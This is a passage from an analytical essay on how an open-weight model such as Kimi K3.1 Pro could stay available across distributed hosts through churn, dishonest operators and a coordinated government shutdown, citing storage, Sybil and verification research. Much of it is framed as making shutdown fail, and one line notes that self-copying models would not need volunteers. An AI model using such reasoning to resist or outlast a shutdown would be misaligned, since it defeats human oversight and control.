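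Files can survive even if Glacier underestimates how many machines will fail at once. If it prepares for a loss of 60 per cent and 80 per cent fail, a file still has a 97.5 per cent chance of surviving. A small email service used Glacier for 140 days on up to 35 machines, and it survived a configuration error that disconnected sixteen of them at once.

Haeberlen and colleagues state that the attacker in their Glacier study cannot choose which machines to destroy. It can destroy only those that share a weakness, and the stored fragments are not concentrated on them. This limits how far their results apply to running a large model, because operators choose machines by price and memory, and those machines are mostly in a few companies' data centres. A government can also look up the companies and order them to stop. Glacier's figures are a better guide to preserving the model's file, since thousands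 of people have downloaded weights for their own reasons and stored them on many kinds of machines.

### Why more hosts may barely help

In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006) tested both approaches against records of real failures. One record covered about 277 machines on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, over fifteen months. The others covered 130 public web servers and a research network of about thirty machines.

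They first checked whether past failures could guide where to store a file's fragments. Using the first half of each record, they grouped machines that tended to fail together, then put each fragment in a different group and measured availability in the second half. Machines did continue to fail in these groups, with 99 per cent of later failures affecting three groups or fewer. But availability hardly improved, because the largest 1 per cent of failures caused most of the unavailability and did not follow the groups. In one test, removing every small failure from the record left unavailability unchanged at 0.03 per cent.

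Ordinary outages are a poor guide to how a model's hosts would fare in a shutdown. Kimi K3's endpoints on OpenRouter have high uptimes, but those figures reflect faults and overloads, and a coordinated shutdown order would be a rare, large event of a different kind.

Nath and colleagues also criticise Glacier's design for assuming a single size of disaster. For a target of 99.99999 per cent availability, assuming that 45 per cent of machines fail, Glacier's formula gives 32 fragments, any six of which are enough to recover the data. On the web-server record, this arrangement achieved only a little over 99.999 per cent. For a target of 99.9 per cent, assuming that 65 per cent fail, the formula gives 31 fragments, when nine would have been enough.

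Adding machines helped much less than the formula for independent failures predicts. When a file needed half of its fragments, going from 20 to 60 fragments cut unavailability by at most a factor of about three. If failures had been independent, unavailability would have fallen exponentially. Small failures become harmless as the number of fragments grows, but a large failure removes a share of the machines, however many there are. If one event removes 60 per cent of all machines, a file that needs half of its fragments will probably be unavailable, and adding fragments makes that more likely.

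A public service that needs half its hosts to carry its traffic is in the same position. If its traffic tripled as it grew from 100 to 300 hosts, the extra hosts wouldn't protect it from an order that removed 60 per cent of them. Files that needed only four fragments, however many existed, kept benefiting from additional fragments. Similarly, a service benefits from having spare capacity or being willing to serve only a few people.

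Correlated failures can even reverse the ranking of two storage designs. Nath and colleagues compared storing four complete copies of the data with storing sixteen fragments, any eight of which could reconstruct it. The fragmented data was about a thirtieth as likely as the copied data to be unavailable when failures were independent, but about a hundred times as likely when failures were as correlated as those of the web servers.

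This matters for a model split into eight blocks with two replicas of each. Such a model also has sixteen hosts and needs at least eight of them, but those eight must include one for each block, whereas any eight fragments are enough for the file. The model is therefore unavailable whenever the file would be, and sometimes when the file would still be available. If its hosts failed as the web servers did, four hosts that each held the complete model would provide much higher availability, although they would need twice as much memory in total.

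Nath and colleagues designed a storage system to withstand a range of failure sizes. They kept seven copies of each item to meet a target of 99.9 per cent availability, and the system achieved 99.927 per cent over eight months on PlanetLab. Designers can therefore plan for events that take out many machines when they have records of such events. No comparable records exist for coordinated shutdowns of AI models, and a government may learn from a failed first attempt.

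Repair can also go wrong after a large loss. When Nath and colleagues replayed an event that had removed 42 of 206 machines, their system tried to replace thousands of lost copies at once. The extra traffic made healthy machines look dead, which set off more repairs. Without limits on simultaneous repairs, the process never finished. A model's surviving hosts could be similarly overloaded if all the displaced users arrived together, or if many would-be hosts tried to download 1.4 terabytes from the same few machines.

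Storage and inference differ most in cost and in how long the loss lasts. Haeberlen and colleagues could use eleven-fold storage because office computers had plenty of empty disk space, but few people have an idle machine with eight B300s. They also assumed that administrators would repair the machines within weeks or months, while a legal order can last indefinitely. These differences matter less for storing the weights alone. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* lists early detection of damage, automatic repair, and greater independence between copies among the most important ways to make stored data last. Copies of a popular model's weights already have much of that independence.

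Nath and colleagues studied machines that mostly ran similar software, and most of these stayed on unless something broke. They expected peer-to-peer networks to fail quite differently, because many losses there happen when people leave.

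## Volunteer hosts that leave

A model can lose all its hosts without anyone ordering a shutdown. Volunteers sell their graphics cards, lose interest or want to use their machines for something else. Engineers call the continual arrival and departure of hosts churn. Over a year or two, the rate at which new hosts arrive usually matters far more than the starting number.

### When nobody replaces the hosts that leave

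Suppose each host stays for L days on average and is equally likely to leave on any given day, however long it has already been running. If there are n hosts, the first departure comes after L/n days on average. The next takes another L/(n − 1) days, and so on down to the last host, which stays for another L days. The average time until no hosts are left is therefore:

T = L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

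With L = 90, T is 264 days for ten hosts, 467 for a hundred and 674 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many hosts keep the model running only about two and a half times as long. Persuading ten hosts to stay twice as long would raise T to 527 days, which is more than finding another ninety hosts would achieve.

These are averages, and someone who depends on the model may want more certainty. The chance that a given host is still there after t days is e^(−t/L), which can replace p in the formula for independent hosts. With ten hosts, the chance that at least one is still running stays at 99.9 per cent or higher for only the first 63 days. A thousand hosts extend this to 448 days.

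A public service runs short of hosts much sooner. If it needs 400 of its 1,000 hosts to carry its traffic, it will have too few after about 83 days. A service that needed 4,000 of its 10,000 hosts would run short at about the same time.

Splitting the model across hosts also shortens the time it stays available, because it stops running when any one block has no hosts. If thirteen hosts each hold the whole model, it stays available for 286 days on average. If 104 hosts each hold one of eight blocks, with thirteen hosts per block, the first block disappears after about 159 days. But if the remaining hosts can switch blocks to fill gaps, the model keeps running until fewer than eight hosts are left, which takes about 237 days.

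Real hosts don't all have the same chance of leaving. Blake and Rodrigues measured the file-sharing network Gnutella in April 2003 and found that the most available 5 per cent of hosts provided 40 per cent of the total service time. Availability was similarly uneven among the machines in SentinelLABS' scan.

The average stay can be very misleading when some hosts stay much longer than others. Suppose 950 of 1,000 hosts stay for 45 days on average, and the other 50 stay for an average of 945 days. The overall average is still 90 days, but the last host leaves after almost twelve years, instead of the 674 days expected if all hosts had the same 90-day average. Few machines would last that long, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally. But it shows that a few dozen committed hosts can matter more than hundreds of casual ones if the aim is to keep at least one host running.

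### When new hosts keep arriving

If a new hosts arrive each day and stay for L days on average, the number present settles around a × L. With one arrival a day and an average stay of 90 days, there will be about 90 hosts. If people decide to join independently of one another, the number present follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none at a given moment is:

P(no hosts) = e^(−aL)

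For 99.9 per cent availability, aL must be about 6.9. With L = 90 days, this takes one new host every 13 days. To have at least ten hosts present 99.9 per cent of the time, aL must be 22.7, which takes one new host every four days. Only the average stay matters in these calculations, so they also hold when a few hosts stay for years and most leave within weeks.

Even a slow, continuing supply of new hosts therefore does more to keep a model available in the long run than a thousand hosts that nobody replaces. The same would be true of models that could copy themselves to new machines, except that they wouldn't need volunteers to provide new hosts.

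The unavailable 0.1 per cent would typically come as an outage of a couple of weeks once every few decades, because the next host arrives 13 days on average after the last remaining one leaves. This assumes a constant arrival rate, which is unlikely. When Kimi K3.1 Pro has a successor, people who want to host the best open-weight model will presumably move to it, and fewer newcomers will choose the old model.

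If an open-weight model loses all its hosts, the loss is temporary, because a new host can almost certainly still get the weights. In Long's proposed network, however, losing every host of one block could be permanent.

A shutdown can remove current hosts, discourage new ones, or both. Suppose one new host arrives each day and hosts stay for an average of 90 days, so that a model has 90 hosts on average.

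| What the shutdown does | Average hosts after 30 days | Average hosts after a year | Chance of at least one host after 30 days | Chance of at least one host after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every host but deters no newcomers | 26 | 88 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Removes no hosts but deters 99% of newcomers | 65 | 2.4 | Almost 100% | 91% |
| Removes every host and deters 99% of newcomers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 23% | 59% |

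If the shutdown only removes hosts, the chance that at least one is running returns to 99.9 per cent in about a week. If it only deters new hosts, the number of hosts falls slowly. Two thirds remain after a month, so the shutdown may seem to have failed at first, but the chance that at least one is running eventually falls to 59 per cent, the same as if the shutdown had also removed every host on the first day.

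Deterrence has to be very strong to achieve this. If it turned away only 90 per cent of newcomers, about nine hosts would remain on average and availability would still be 99.99 per cent. For a small model that attracted a hundred new hosts a day, deterring 99 per cent would leave one new host a day, enough to keep 90 running. Shortening stays is as effective as deterring newcomers, because the number of hosts depends on a multiplied by L. A shutdown that made hosts leave after nine days instead of 90 would also cut their number by nine tenths.

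Some people may also start hosting a model because a government has tried to shut it down. The formula counts them like any other new hosts.

### How long it takes to replace a host

A new host has to download the weights before it can do anything. A terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, a speed that some home connections reach. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 31 hours, while a model with 14 billion weights takes a little over nine minutes. A data centre with a connection a hundred times as fast could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in less than 20 minutes.

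A model can stay available with very few hosts if those that leave are replaced quickly. Suppose an organisation wants two complete hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Each stays for 90 days on average, and whenever one leaves, another machine immediately starts downloading the weights. Each of the two places is then empty 1.4 per cent of the time. If departures are independent, both are empty only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the model is available about 99.98 per cent of the time for as long as the organisation can find replacements.

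Slow downloads lose more hosts when stays are short. If hosts stay for 90 days on average, counted from the start of the download, nearly 99 per cent finish a 31-hour download. If they stay for one day on average, only about 27 per cent finish, and the rest leave before answering any requests.

The source's upload speed can also be a bottleneck. If only one machine had the weights and could upload them at 100 megabits a second, the first new copy would take 31 hours. If every machine with a complete copy then uploaded it to one new machine at a time, the number of copies would double every 31 hours and exceed a thousand after about 13 days. With thousands of copies already in existence, newcomers would rarely have to wait that long.

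Blake and Rodrigues worked out what churn costs a network that has to store its own data. When a host joins, it downloads its share, and when a host leaves for good, other machines must make new copies of whatever it held. On average, each host therefore needs this much bandwidth:

bandwidth per host = 2 × data per host ÷ average stay

"High Availability, Scalable Storage, Dynamic Peer Networks: Pick Two" argues that a network can't combine high availability, large amounts of data and rapidly changing membership. High availability requires many copies, larger amounts of data take more bandwidth to copy, and rapid changes in membership mean the copies have to be remade repeatedly. The paper calculates that a million cable-modem users would each have had to stay connected for a month to maintain 1,000 terabytes with twenty-fold redundancy. Maintaining the copies alone would have used half of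 each connection's bandwidth.

Some departures are temporary, so a network can save bandwidth by waiting before it replaces a missing host. On Gnutella, waiting could cut the traffic by a factor of about thirty. But the network would then count many absent machines as members, so it would need more copies of each item. For 99.9999 per cent availability, it might need 120 complete copies. Erasure coding reduced the storage needed to fifteen times the size of the data, which made it just about feasible to store one terabyte.

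Only about 5,000 of the 33,000 Gnutella hosts in this calculation were usually available. Blake and Rodrigues estimated that five dedicated PCs with good connections could have provided the same service, and asked why anyone would use so many unreliable machines instead. One reason, which they left out of their calculations, is that five PCs are much easier to shut down.

In *Quantifying the Tradeoffs Between Distributed Hash Tables and Distributed Directories*, Weatherspoon, Chun and colleagues (2004) accepted that the overhead was prohibitive for systems that tied storage closely to the network for finding data. They argued that storing data and finding it need separate policies. For a model, this could mean letting short-lived machines help users find hosts while only long-lived ones hold the weights.

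The argument is weaker for the weights of a single model than it was for large archives in 2003. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes, and home connections are much faster now. In Blake and Rodrigues' table, a typical home user in 2005 would have needed 120 days to upload half a terabyte. By their formula, a host that held all of Kimi K3.1 Pro and stayed for 90 days would need 2.9 megabits a second. If every host held the full model, each would need only half that speed, because the remaining hosts would already have everything a departing host held. But if they stayed for only a day, they would still need about 130 megabits a second.

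### Software for hosts that come and go

*Parallax* cites SETI@home as an early example of volunteer computing. That project used idle home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Each computer worked on its own piece of data, so a volunteer who left only delayed that piece. When a language model is split across volunteers' computers, a departure can interrupt an answer that many other machines are also working on.

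*Petals* (2022) addressed this harder problem, and in a 2023 follow-up Borzunov and colleagues tested what happened when links in a chain of servers failed. They ran a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM in four stages and made a set proportion of the transfers between stages fail. They compared Petals, which rebuilds only the lost part of the work, with ordinary software that restarts the whole answer.

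Without failures, the ordinary software generated 1,024 tokens faster than Petals, at 15.5 tokens a second against 10.7. When one transfer in a thousand failed, the ordinary software slowed to 0.48 tokens a second and Petals to 7.76. Generating 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 transfers, so at that failure rate the ordinary software had less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing an attempt without a failure. When one transfer in a hundred failed, the ordinary software didn't finish within an hour, while Petals produced 2.17 tokens a second.

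These tests cover one risk to a long chain of home computers. In the earlier example, 93 computers took more than an hour to produce a long answer from Kimi K3. If each stayed for 90 days on average, the chance of one leaving during that hour would be about 4 per cent. If each stayed for only a day, about four would leave during each answer. Petals' method would then be essential, and each recovery would further slow an already very slow service.

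Petals is also designed to keep every block covered. Servers regularly list their blocks and speed in a shared directory, and a new server chooses the blocks where it would help most. Existing servers periodically check whether they should switch blocks. If every server holding a block leaves, some of the remaining servers load it, provided that they have enough memory between them.

Borzunov and colleagues also ran the full BLOOM model on fourteen machines in Europe and North America, some owned by individuals and others by university laboratories. Together the machines produced about 0.8 tokens a second, more than four times the theoretical maximum for one GPU that keeps loading weights from ordinary memory. The test showed that volunteers' machines could run a large model together in 2023, but it did not measure how long volunteers would stay.

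The developers have since largely stopped updating the software. As of January 2025, its latest release was from 6 September 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals*. In May 2026, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as 7 September 2024, although the project had not been formally archived. These dates are weak evidence of how many volunteers still run Petals. But hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro would require software that supports it, so a volunteer network can fall behind when its programmers leave, even if its hosts stay.

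Parallax handles departures in much the same way as Petals, but with more central planning. It assigns each new GPU the layers that have the least computing capacity. When a GPU leaves, the software removes it from the directory. If this leaves some layers without a host or makes the load too uneven, the software works out a new arrangement for the whole network. Working out the arrangement takes less than a hundredth of a second for 256 GPUs.

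Loading the new layers takes much longer. Downloading enough layers to fill a 24-gigabyte card would take 32 minutes at 100 megabits a second. A copy already on the owner's hard drive would avoid this delay. Parallax's tests used seven GPUs in data centres and did not measure the effects of departures, so they are evidence about speed but not about how well the network would cope with volunteers leaving.

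Two systems presented in 2026 put less emphasis on splitting models between strangers. One, *PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), uses contributors' machines and forwards requests between them. Forwarding cut delays by more than half compared with the same design without it. The system first appeared in *GenTorrent* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025). The design assumes that the machines running models are fairly stable. Its churn test covers the users' computers that relay messages, which are much easier to replace than a machine with a large model in memory.

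OpenTela has the longest record of actual use among these systems. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ran for more than 22 months and handled over 13 million requests from more than 1,000 researchers, across 142 models. Its hosts are institutional, mainly parts of the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Researchers there often get machines for a fixed period, such as up to twelve hours, after which a model has to stop or move.

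OpenTela therefore has far more churn than a network whose hosts stay for 90 days. If hosts arrived at random and stayed for twelve hours, a model would need a new host about every 104 minutes to be available 99.9 per cent of the time. An institution can manage with fewer new hosts by starting each one before the last one stops. The Swiss operators also keep a small group of machines for models that should always be available.

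Each OpenTela machine keeps its own list of which machines are running which models and regularly exchanges updates with others. In tests with up to 128 machines, 95 per cent of them learned of a change within a second, and the slowest took about ten seconds. If a host fails, the service sends the request to another one, unless the user has already started receiving the answer word by word. In that case, the user's software has to try again.

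Yao and colleagues also stopped machines at random during a test with up to 64 GPUs. The system's text output rose and fell with the number of hosts, but no user received an error message. The test lasted less than an hour and always left some hosts running.

OpenTela's record shows that software can keep a service running while its machines constantly change. It is weaker evidence about volunteer hosts, because the same institutions keep supplying new machines. It is even weaker evidence about a shutdown, because the three main groups of machines are all at one Swiss supercomputing centre, and an order to that centre could stop them all at once.

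### Why hosts stay

Payment gives people a reason to host a model they don't use themselves. It also gives the remaining hosts more reason to stay when others leave, because they get more customers and, judging by Lin and Zhang's figures, a graphics card makes money only when it is busy. Unpaid volunteers have less reason to stay, since the extra traffic raises their electricity bills and leaves them less time to use their own machines.

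This balance depends on customers staying. WWW.Serve, a system by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), pays hosts in credits and lets them join or leave at any time. In one test, two of its four hosts left, and users' waiting times rose sharply as the other two became overloaded. If users left because of such delays, the remaining hosts would earn less.

Under reciprocity, people host a model because they want to use the network themselves. WWW.Serve's hosts earn credits by answering other hosts' requests and spend them when they have too much work of their own. PlanetServe also gives contributors credits. Credits suit universities and small companies whose busy hours differ. They give hosts who already have enough computing power little reason to stay, unless the credits can be exchanged for money, as Wang, Xia and colleagues suggest they could be.

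Blake and Rodrigues thought letting people use bandwidth in proportion to what they contributed was reasonable, although hard to enforce. They were more doubtful that good service alone would keep a network's members. If a network became less popular and some hosts left, the service would get worse, giving the others less reason to stay. A shutdown that removed only part of a network could start the same decline.

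Petals relied more on goodwill. Anyone who hosts ten or more blocks can have their name shown on a public page as thanks, according to its instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The developers seem to have doubted that volunteering would be enough. According to an early version of the instructions, they were working on "bloom points", which people could earn by donating GPU time and spend on faster service or perhaps other rewards.

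Conviction is harder to assess, because there are no measurements from these systems of how long people stay for political or moral reasons. It may be the motive most likely to survive a shutdown order, since a committed volunteer doesn't need customers, and the order may even strengthen the commitment. Such volunteers would probably be few, but if a model runs on a gaming computer, a few could be enough to keep it available.

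The largest models are too expensive for most volunteers to host. For at least one host to be present 99.9 per cent of the time, an average of seven machines would be needed, each with eight B300s. Renting them at SemiAnalysis' prices would cost roughly $90,000 to $120,000 a month. A company, a university or a government could pay that if it wanted the model for its own work, but a group of volunteers would probably need donations or paying customers.

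An organisation that uses a model every day may be the host most likely to stay, but it has little reason to serve the public. Payment can attract operators who will serve the public, but some of them will care only about the money and may find it cheaper to fake the work than to do it.

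## Dishonest and hostile operators

A host that only pretends to run a model still looks available because it accepts requests and returns text, so every calculation so far would count it. But someone who requests Kimi K3.1 Pro and gets an answer from a much smaller model has not reached Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a hundred such hosts could provide no replicas of it.

### What dishonest operators want

Most dishonest operators probably want to save money, which they can do by secretly substituting a smaller model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a machine with eight B300s, whereas a model with 27 billion weights fits on a gaming card and may do about as well on easy questions. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such swaps at services that resell access to well-known models, most of them closed, without disclosing where they get it. They sent selected questions to 24 endpoints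 at three popular resellers and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test and three more gave suspicious results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent of a set of medical questions right through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers.

A failed test is evidence of a swap but not proof. Companies that host open-weight models under their own names seem much more reliable, since every version of Kimi K3 that Artificial Analysis tested scored at least 95 per cent of the reference.

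Hosts can also run the right model badly by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some companies' versions of Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. It also mentions a fault at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone found it. Moonshot now publishes a test that customers can run on any company's version of its models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that quality varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it.

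Some operators may want to change the model's answers. They could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, or retrain the model slightly to favour a product or a political party. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested three hidden instructions, which told a model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and praise tacos. The draft framework for open inference networks by Wang and colleagues also accounts for hosts that tell different participants different things.

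An operator can read people's prompts while still answering them perfectly. Another party could set up many hosts on a network and answer honestly for months, planning all along to switch them off together at a time of its choosing. Until then, the hosts would behave just like volunteers' hosts, so nobody else would know that they formed a single failure domain.

### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a large network of strangers can't rule this out without a central authority to vouch for its members, except under unrealistic conditions.

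A computer connected to others only over a network cannot tell directly whether two names belong to the same machine. Strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, the network could send every member a hard puzzle at the same moment. But a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest member could solve ten puzzles and so hold ten names. If the network tested members at different times, the party could reuse one machine for every test and hold as many names as it liked.

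Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because a party that controls enough accepted names to vouch for a new one can add more without limit.

AI hosts differ very widely in computing power. At the speeds OpenZeka measured, a single machine with eight B300s could answer 64 test questions at once under 64 names. Douceur's result also shows how such differences reduce the number of dishonest operators a network can tolerate. A network that can tolerate a third of its names being dishonest can tolerate only about one operator in thirty being dishonest if each dishonest operator can hold ten names.

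Suppose one party secretly runs a share s of a large network's hosts, and the network places r replicas on hosts at random. The chance that all of them are on that party's hosts is:

P(all replicas belong to one party) = s^r

With s = 0.5 and r = 3, this is 12.5 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes ten replicas.

Fewer hosts survive a shutdown if a party that runs some of them leaves while it is happening. If each honest host has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, 66 hosts are enough for a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one remains. If half of all hosts belong to a party that will leave, a randomly chosen host has a 5 per cent chance of remaining, and the number needed rises to 135.

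Splitting the model across hosts makes it easier for one party to interrupt the service. With eight blocks and three replicas of each, a party with half the hosts would have a 66 per cent chance of holding every replica of at least one block. It could therefore probably interrupt the service by leaving, at least until other hosts reloaded the missing block.

These figures assume random placement, but some networks let hosts choose their own blocks. Petals sends new hosts to the blocks that need them most. A rule like this could steer honest hosts away from a block that seems to have plenty of replicas, even if one party owns them all.

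### Outvoting the liars

A user who doesn't trust any single host can ask several the same question and accept the majority's answer. If at most f of them lie, 2f + 1 hosts are enough, because at least f + 1 will be honest.

But the user doesn't know f in advance. If 20 per cent of a large network's hosts lie and the user picks three at random, the chance that at least two of them lie is 10.4 per cent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). The user would need to pick 21 hosts to get the chance of a lying majority below 0.1 per cent.

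| Share of hosts that lie | Hosts for a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest | Hosts for a 99.9% chance of an honest majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 21 |
| 30% | 6 | 55 |
| 40% | 8 | 235 |
| 50% | 10 | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that all the liars give the same false answer. Liars who didn't coordinate would split their votes and be easier to defeat.

Voting requires a separate run of the model for each vote, so a service that sent each question to 21 hosts would need 21 times the capacity and would show the prompt to 21 operators. If one host in five collected prompts, sending a question to 21 hosts instead of one would raise the chance of reaching a collector from 20 to 99 per cent. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) acknowledges that copying a service across several machines does not improve privacy, since each machine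 generally has to read the request to carry it out.

Hosts that must agree without a trusted coordinator, for instance on which host holds which block or how much each has earned, need even more honest members. Castro and Liskov explain why tolerating f faulty hosts takes at least 3f + 1 hosts in total when messages can be delayed. Since f of the n hosts may never reply, the others must be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the silent hosts might be honest ones with slow connections, and f of the replies might be lies. The remaining n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the f lies, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating ten dishonest hosts therefore takes 31 hosts instead of 21.

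Their method assumes that hosts fail independently, which they say requires different software, passwords and administrators. A Sybil attack breaks that assumption because one administrator runs hosts under several names.

The method also requires honest hosts to give identical answers, but the same model often answers the same prompt differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. A simple vote on the exact wording could therefore fail even if every host were honest.

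In a pipeline of eight blocks, one dishonest host is enough to corrupt the answer. If 20 per cent of hosts are dishonest, the chance that all eight are honest is only 17 per cent. Having three hosts vote on each block's results takes 24 hosts and raises the chance of an honest majority in every block to 42 per cent, which is far too low for a useful service.

A shutdown can turn a minority of dishonest hosts into a majority. Suppose a hostile party runs 200 of 1,000 hosts and keeps them on while a shutdown stops 90 per cent of the other 800. Its 200 hosts then outnumber the 80 honest hosts still running, and it will win most votes.

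### Checking the work

Checking an answer can be much faster than producing it. A host has to generate tokens one at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer and can run all its tokens through the model together.

Estimates of the saving vary widely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with strangers' machines, says the checker can be up to 100 times as fast as the host. Karvonen and colleagues give a typical gain of three to five times, and Lin and Zhang assume that a check takes about as much computation as generating the answer. The saving probably depends on how busy the host is, because a host that handles many requests together already uses its chips efficiently. Whatever the saving, the checker needs a machine that can run the model, so anyone able to check other hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro could also host it.

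*TOPLOC* proposes that each host record a fingerprint of its computation. A model's last layer produces thousands of numbers for every token. Once every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest and their positions in 258 bytes. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. Rounding affects the largest numbers least, so two honest hosts should get closely matching results even on different chips.

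Ong and colleagues rejected an answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers failed to match. Honest machines never had more than 28 mismatches, while the hidden instructions about vitamins, homelessness and tacos caused at least 67. Substituting a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the models were mostly small, with 8 to 10 billion weights.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it once to make a valid fingerprint, which takes relatively little compute. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also found it hard to distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit versions of a model, and expect slight retraining to be even harder to detect.

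Karvonen and colleagues close the first gap by checking the choice of tokens. The software uses random numbers to pick each token, and if the host and checker use the same numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token. In tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. A small model would pick different tokens, so a host could no longer pass off its text as the large model's.

With this method, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a host had secretly rounded a model from 16 bits to 4. A host can't cheat this way with Kimi K3, whose official version is already 4-bit, but it could round the model further or swap in a smaller one. The smallest changes were harder to detect, especially when the host and the checker used different kinds of chips. The method needs many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens as the original. It is therefore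 much better at catching a host that always cheats than one that corrupts a single important answer.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has other hosts check the work. A scheduler randomly picks one host to run each block and several to check it. Each checker commits to its results before learning which ones it must reveal, so it can't skip the work and approve everything. The checkers then vote, and those that disagree with the majority lose part of a deposit. A host that disputes the vote can appeal once to a larger group.

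Because the checkers vote, a dishonest majority can again decide the result. If 40 of 100 checkers are dishonest, a random five will have a dishonest majority 31 per cent of the time. An appeal helps only if most of the network's checkers are honest, and it may need many checkers. By the VeriLLM formula, 39 are enough for a 99.9 per cent chance of a correct verdict if 80 per cent of all checkers are honest, but the number rises to 346 if only 60 per cent are.

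VeriLLM estimates that checking an answer takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to produce it, although in one test with a 7-billion-weight model the check took 2.6 per cent as long as producing the answer. The system doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't check answers from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Lin and Zhang use withheld pay and random checks to make cheating lose money on average, rather than trying to catch every cheat.

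Suppose the network checks each answer with probability p, and a check catches a cheat with probability d. A host that cheats on one answer saves at most the price of that answer, because honest work would otherwise lose money. If the network catches it, the host loses all the pay still being withheld. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

p × d × withheld pay ≥ price of one answer

A host that gives 2,000 answers a day and waits seven days for its money is owed for 14,000 answers. With d = 0.9, the network has to check at least one answer in 12,600, or about 0.16 answers a day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, to about 0.3 checks a day. A host that gives ten times as many answers is owed ten times as much, so the daily number of checks stays the same.

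For a network of 1,000 such hosts, this means about 320 checks a day for two million answers. Asking three hosts to vote on every answer would require four million extra runs of the model.

The scheme also makes it less useful for a cheat to change names. A new host has no withheld pay to lose, so the network checks nearly all of its first answers and then gradually fewer. At 2,000 answers a day, a host goes through about 21 checks before it has a full week's pay at stake. A cheat using a new name would have to start this process again.

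False alarms are the main weakness, because an honest host that fails a check also loses a week's pay. With 0.16 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this would happen about once every 630 days and cost the host 1.1 per cent of its income. Lin and Zhang assume that honest hosts would tolerate a loss of 1 per cent. Their general condition is:

f/d ≤ ε/γ

Here f is the false-alarm rate, not the number of liars as above. ε is the share of income that honest hosts will accept losing, and γ is the gain from cheating as a multiple of the answer's price. With ε = 1 per cent, γ = 1 and d = 0.9, f can't exceed 0.9 per cent at the minimum number of checks. The recommended 0.3 checks a day gives honest hosts twice as many chances of a false alarm, so the limit falls to 0.45 per cent. Withholding pay for longer doesn't help, because it raises the cost of a false alarm as much as it raises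 the penalty for cheating.

Existing tests may not be accurate enough. VeriLLM's chosen settings caught 99.85 per cent of attacks but wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of honest runs. Under Lin and Zhang's scheme, honest hosts would lose about 2 per cent of their income even with the minimum number of checks, unless appeals reversed many of the false alarms. Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, and the repeated ones gave identical answers. But all of them seem to have gone to the same type of graphics card, so they provide very little evidence about how a network of mixed home computers would behave.

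The calculation also depends on why hosts cheat. If someone paid a host 1,000 times the price of an answer to corrupt that answer, γ would be 1,000. The network would then need at least 159 checks per host per day and a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that γ could exceed 1 if hosts sold users' prompts. They also assume that checkers don't collude with hosts.

These measures against cheating do not deter a party that plans to leave, because its hosts can answer honestly and collect their pay until they go. VeriLLM returns a departing host's deposit after a waiting period, provided that nobody has found the host cheating.

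### Deciding who may join

Testing a model's answers cannot reveal that its operator is reading prompts or planning to leave. Protecting a network from such operators requires knowing something about them before they join.

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the most commonly proposed solution is trusted certification, in which an authority gives each participant exactly one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people's identities by hand or in person, and cancel any that are lost or stolen. This would deal with false names, but a properly identified operator could still read prompts.

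A certificate authority would also create a failure domain. Someone who wanted to shut down the network could order the authority to cancel every certificate, or demand its list of members and approach them one by one. If the order only stopped the authority from admitting new hosts, existing hosts could continue, but their number would gradually shrink as some left and could not be replaced.

The authority may be less obvious than an office that checks passports. Douceur describes a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. Another system used secret keys built into hardware, so it relied on the company behind them. Chips that hide prompts from a machine's owner might solve the privacy problem, but users would have to trust the chips' maker.

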